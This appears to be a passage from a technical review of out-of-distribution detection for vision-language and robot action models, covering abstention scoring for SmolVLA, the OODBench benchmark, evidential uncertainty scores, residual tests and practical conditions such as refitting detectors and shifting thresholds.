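Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, score the situation before the robot moves. For SmolVLA, their main model, the method works as follows:

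1. Average the vision encoder's patch vectors, and separately average the language model's vectors for the instruction. Scale both averages to length one and join them into a vector with 1,728 coordinates.
2. Use PCA to reduce this vector to 64 dimensions, which keep 95% of the variance.
3. Fit a mixture of three normal distributions to reference data, mainly from successful runs. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of the three.
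4. Let a small network, trained on successful and failed runs, choose from the score whether to act, think or abstain.

If the network chooses "think", the VLM describes the scene and suggests subgoals. The system adds this text to the instruction and scores the situation again. It acts only if the new score indicates a familiar situation.

The score measures distance within the subspace. Izzo and colleagues treat the other 1,664 dimensions as noise, so the detector can't detect novelty that lies only in them. Their experiments don't include a residual score, so they don't show how much discarding these dimensions hurts detection.

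Using the dominant directions alone, the method predicted π0's failures with an AUROC of 92.2% on LIBERO and 94.1% on LIBERO-PRO, a version with altered objects, positions and tasks. SAFE's simple network reached 82.2% and 89.5% on the same runs. Most of the useful information came from the image. On the three-way decision, SmolVLA's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 85.8% with both inputs, 84.3% with the image alone and 54.8% with the instruction alone.

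The team also fine-tuned SmolVLA for a small robot arm and tried 30 tasks three times each.

| Tasks | Success without the detector | Success with it | Abstentions | Abstentions that prevented a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.0% | 96.7% | 0 of 30 | none |
| Familiar, with new objects nearby | 36.7% | 50.0% | 15 of 30 | 11 |
| New objects or ambiguous instructions | 6.7% | 13.3% | 25 of 30 | 23 |

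Overall, 34 of the 40 abstentions prevented a failure, but within each group of tasks, abstaining at random would have done about as well. With new objects nearby, 73% of abstentions prevented a failure, compared with a 63% failure rate without the detector. For the least familiar tasks, the figures were 92% and 93%. The detector seems to have distinguished between kinds of task rather than identified which runs would fail, though the samples are small. It also checks only once, at the start, so it can't respond to later problems.

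### What counts as OOD for a generative model

A generative VLM usually has no fixed list of classes, and its developers often keep the training data private. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines OOD by how well a model has learned to connect an object with its name. An object counts as OOD if it is mostly unrelated to the main content of the picture or appears in an unusual form.

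The benchmark uses CLIP and BLIP-2, which both match images to text, to find out-of-distribution (OOD) objects. A model marks an object as OOD if the match between the image and the object's name scores below 0.05, or if another name matches better. The "simple" OOD group contains cases that only one model marks, and the "hard" group contains cases that both mark. People then check a sample. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, built from everyday photographs and street scenes.

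Each item is a question about whether the image contains an object, phrased either directly or in the negative. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten models tested.

| Model | ID | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
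| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Accuracy fell by 22 to 33 points from ID to hard OOD items across the ten models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard OOD items to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ID items to 78.1%. Most of these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

The selection method explains part of the drop, because it picks objects that two models match poorly. Some of the tested models also use a version of CLIP as their image encoder and may share CLIP's weaknesses. Replacing one or both of the selecting models changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, but the replacements learn in a similar way to the originals.

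OODBench measures how well models answer questions, not how well a detector works. It is also hard to use for testing image-level detectors, because it applies the OOD label to an object and its name rather than to the whole image. In a street photograph, for example, a large bus could be ID and a tiny traffic light OOD, but a residual of the image's embedding gives only one score for the whole photograph.

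### Ignorance and conflict in hidden features

In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study OOD failures alongside hallucinations, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass safety rules) and adversarial images. They note that researchers have studied OOD inputs less in these models.

Their method uses the features just before the model's final word scores. It treats these features as evidence for or against each possible output and computes two kinds of uncertainty. Conflict is high when the same output has strong evidence both for and against it. Ignorance is high when there is little evidence against the possible outputs. If eⱼ is the total evidence against output j, then

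$$\text{ignorance}=\sum_j e^{-e_j}.$$

With two possible outputs and no evidence against either, ignorance is 2. If the evidence against each is 3, ignorance falls to about 0.1. The method averages these values over all the words in an answer. It requires no training. It doesn't compare the features with a reference subspace, so it isn't a residual or null-space test.

The OOD test has 1,300 yes-or-no questions. AUROC here measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones, not OOD images from ID images.

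| Model | Conflict | Ignorance | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 80.9% | 99.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.6% | 99.7% | 78.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 79.1% | 79.5% | 72.9% |
| MoF-Models-7B | 97.9% | 99.9% | 63.0% |

Ignorance did best on OOD failures, while conflict did better on hallucinations, averaging 76.1% against 65.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that OOD failures come mainly from missing information and hallucinations from internal contradictions.

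The near-perfect OOD results need checking. Qwen answered only 27% of the questions correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the right answer was usually the same word, a score could separate right from wrong answers by separating "yes" from "no". The paper also reports an area under the precision–recall curve of only 70.1% for ignorance on Qwen. With 1,300 questions and 27% accuracy, an AUROC of 99.7% should give an area above 95%, whether right or wrong answers count as positive.

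### The missing residual test

There seems to be no published test of a residual or null-space score on the hidden states of a generative VLM, although a small one may have been missed. The closest studies train a network to predict wrong answers. The probes of Kogilathota and colleagues detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 93% on three models. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden states with the words of the answer and their probabilities, and improves AUROC by up to 5% over earlier methods. Both approaches need examples of right and wrong answers.

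In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) apply OOD detection to text-only language models. They treat the choice of each next word as a classification problem, which lets them adapt OOD scores from image classifiers without training a new network. They report high accuracy at detecting hallucinations in reasoning tasks.

A residual test on a generative VLM would be easy to run, but harder to interpret than one on CLIP. A test at the last question token would need reference data with typical questions as well as typical images. The VLA-FAIL results also suggest fitting separate statistics for each position. In X-VLA's drawer task, using one mean and covariance matrix for all positions worsened the delay measure from 0.19 to 0.24.

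### Conditions of use

All these detectors need the model's internal vectors, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only through an online service. Huang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. A user can instead run an open encoder such as CLIP on the same images, but this shows only which images are unusual for CLIP. Other methods need only the model's answers. They check whether the answers stay consistent when the user rephrases the question, or ask the model to judge its own answer.

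The user also needs a representative sample of ID data. VLA-FAIL requires the data used for fine-tuning, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. A sample from one laboratory or camera may miss variation that is normal elsewhere. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) points out that storage can be a problem for detectors that keep training features. A residual test avoids this by keeping only the mean and the principal components after fitting. For 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings and 100 components, that is about 52,000 numbers.

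Updating the model means refitting the detector, even if the new version is just as good. If an update rotated the flat cloud from the first section, with standard deviations of 2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, by 90 degrees, all distances between embeddings would stay the same, but a typical ID point at (2, 0) would move to (0, 2). Its residual under the old principal space would rise from 0 to 2, or twenty times the original vertical standard deviation. Izzo and colleagues refitted their detector after fine-tuning SmolVLA for the new arm. The SAFE team trained separate detectors for two versions of the same VLA because their feature spaces differed. Fine-tuning can also remove information that a detector needs, which refitting won't restore.

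Thresholds need checking even when the model stays the same, because the ID data can change. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold of 1.16 flags 5% of ID images. If a new camera raises every score by 0.1, the same threshold flags 26% of them. Tracking the share of flagged images would reveal the change, but not whether the camera or the content caused it. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged images before resetting the threshold, because a routine reset could hide a real increase in novel inputs.
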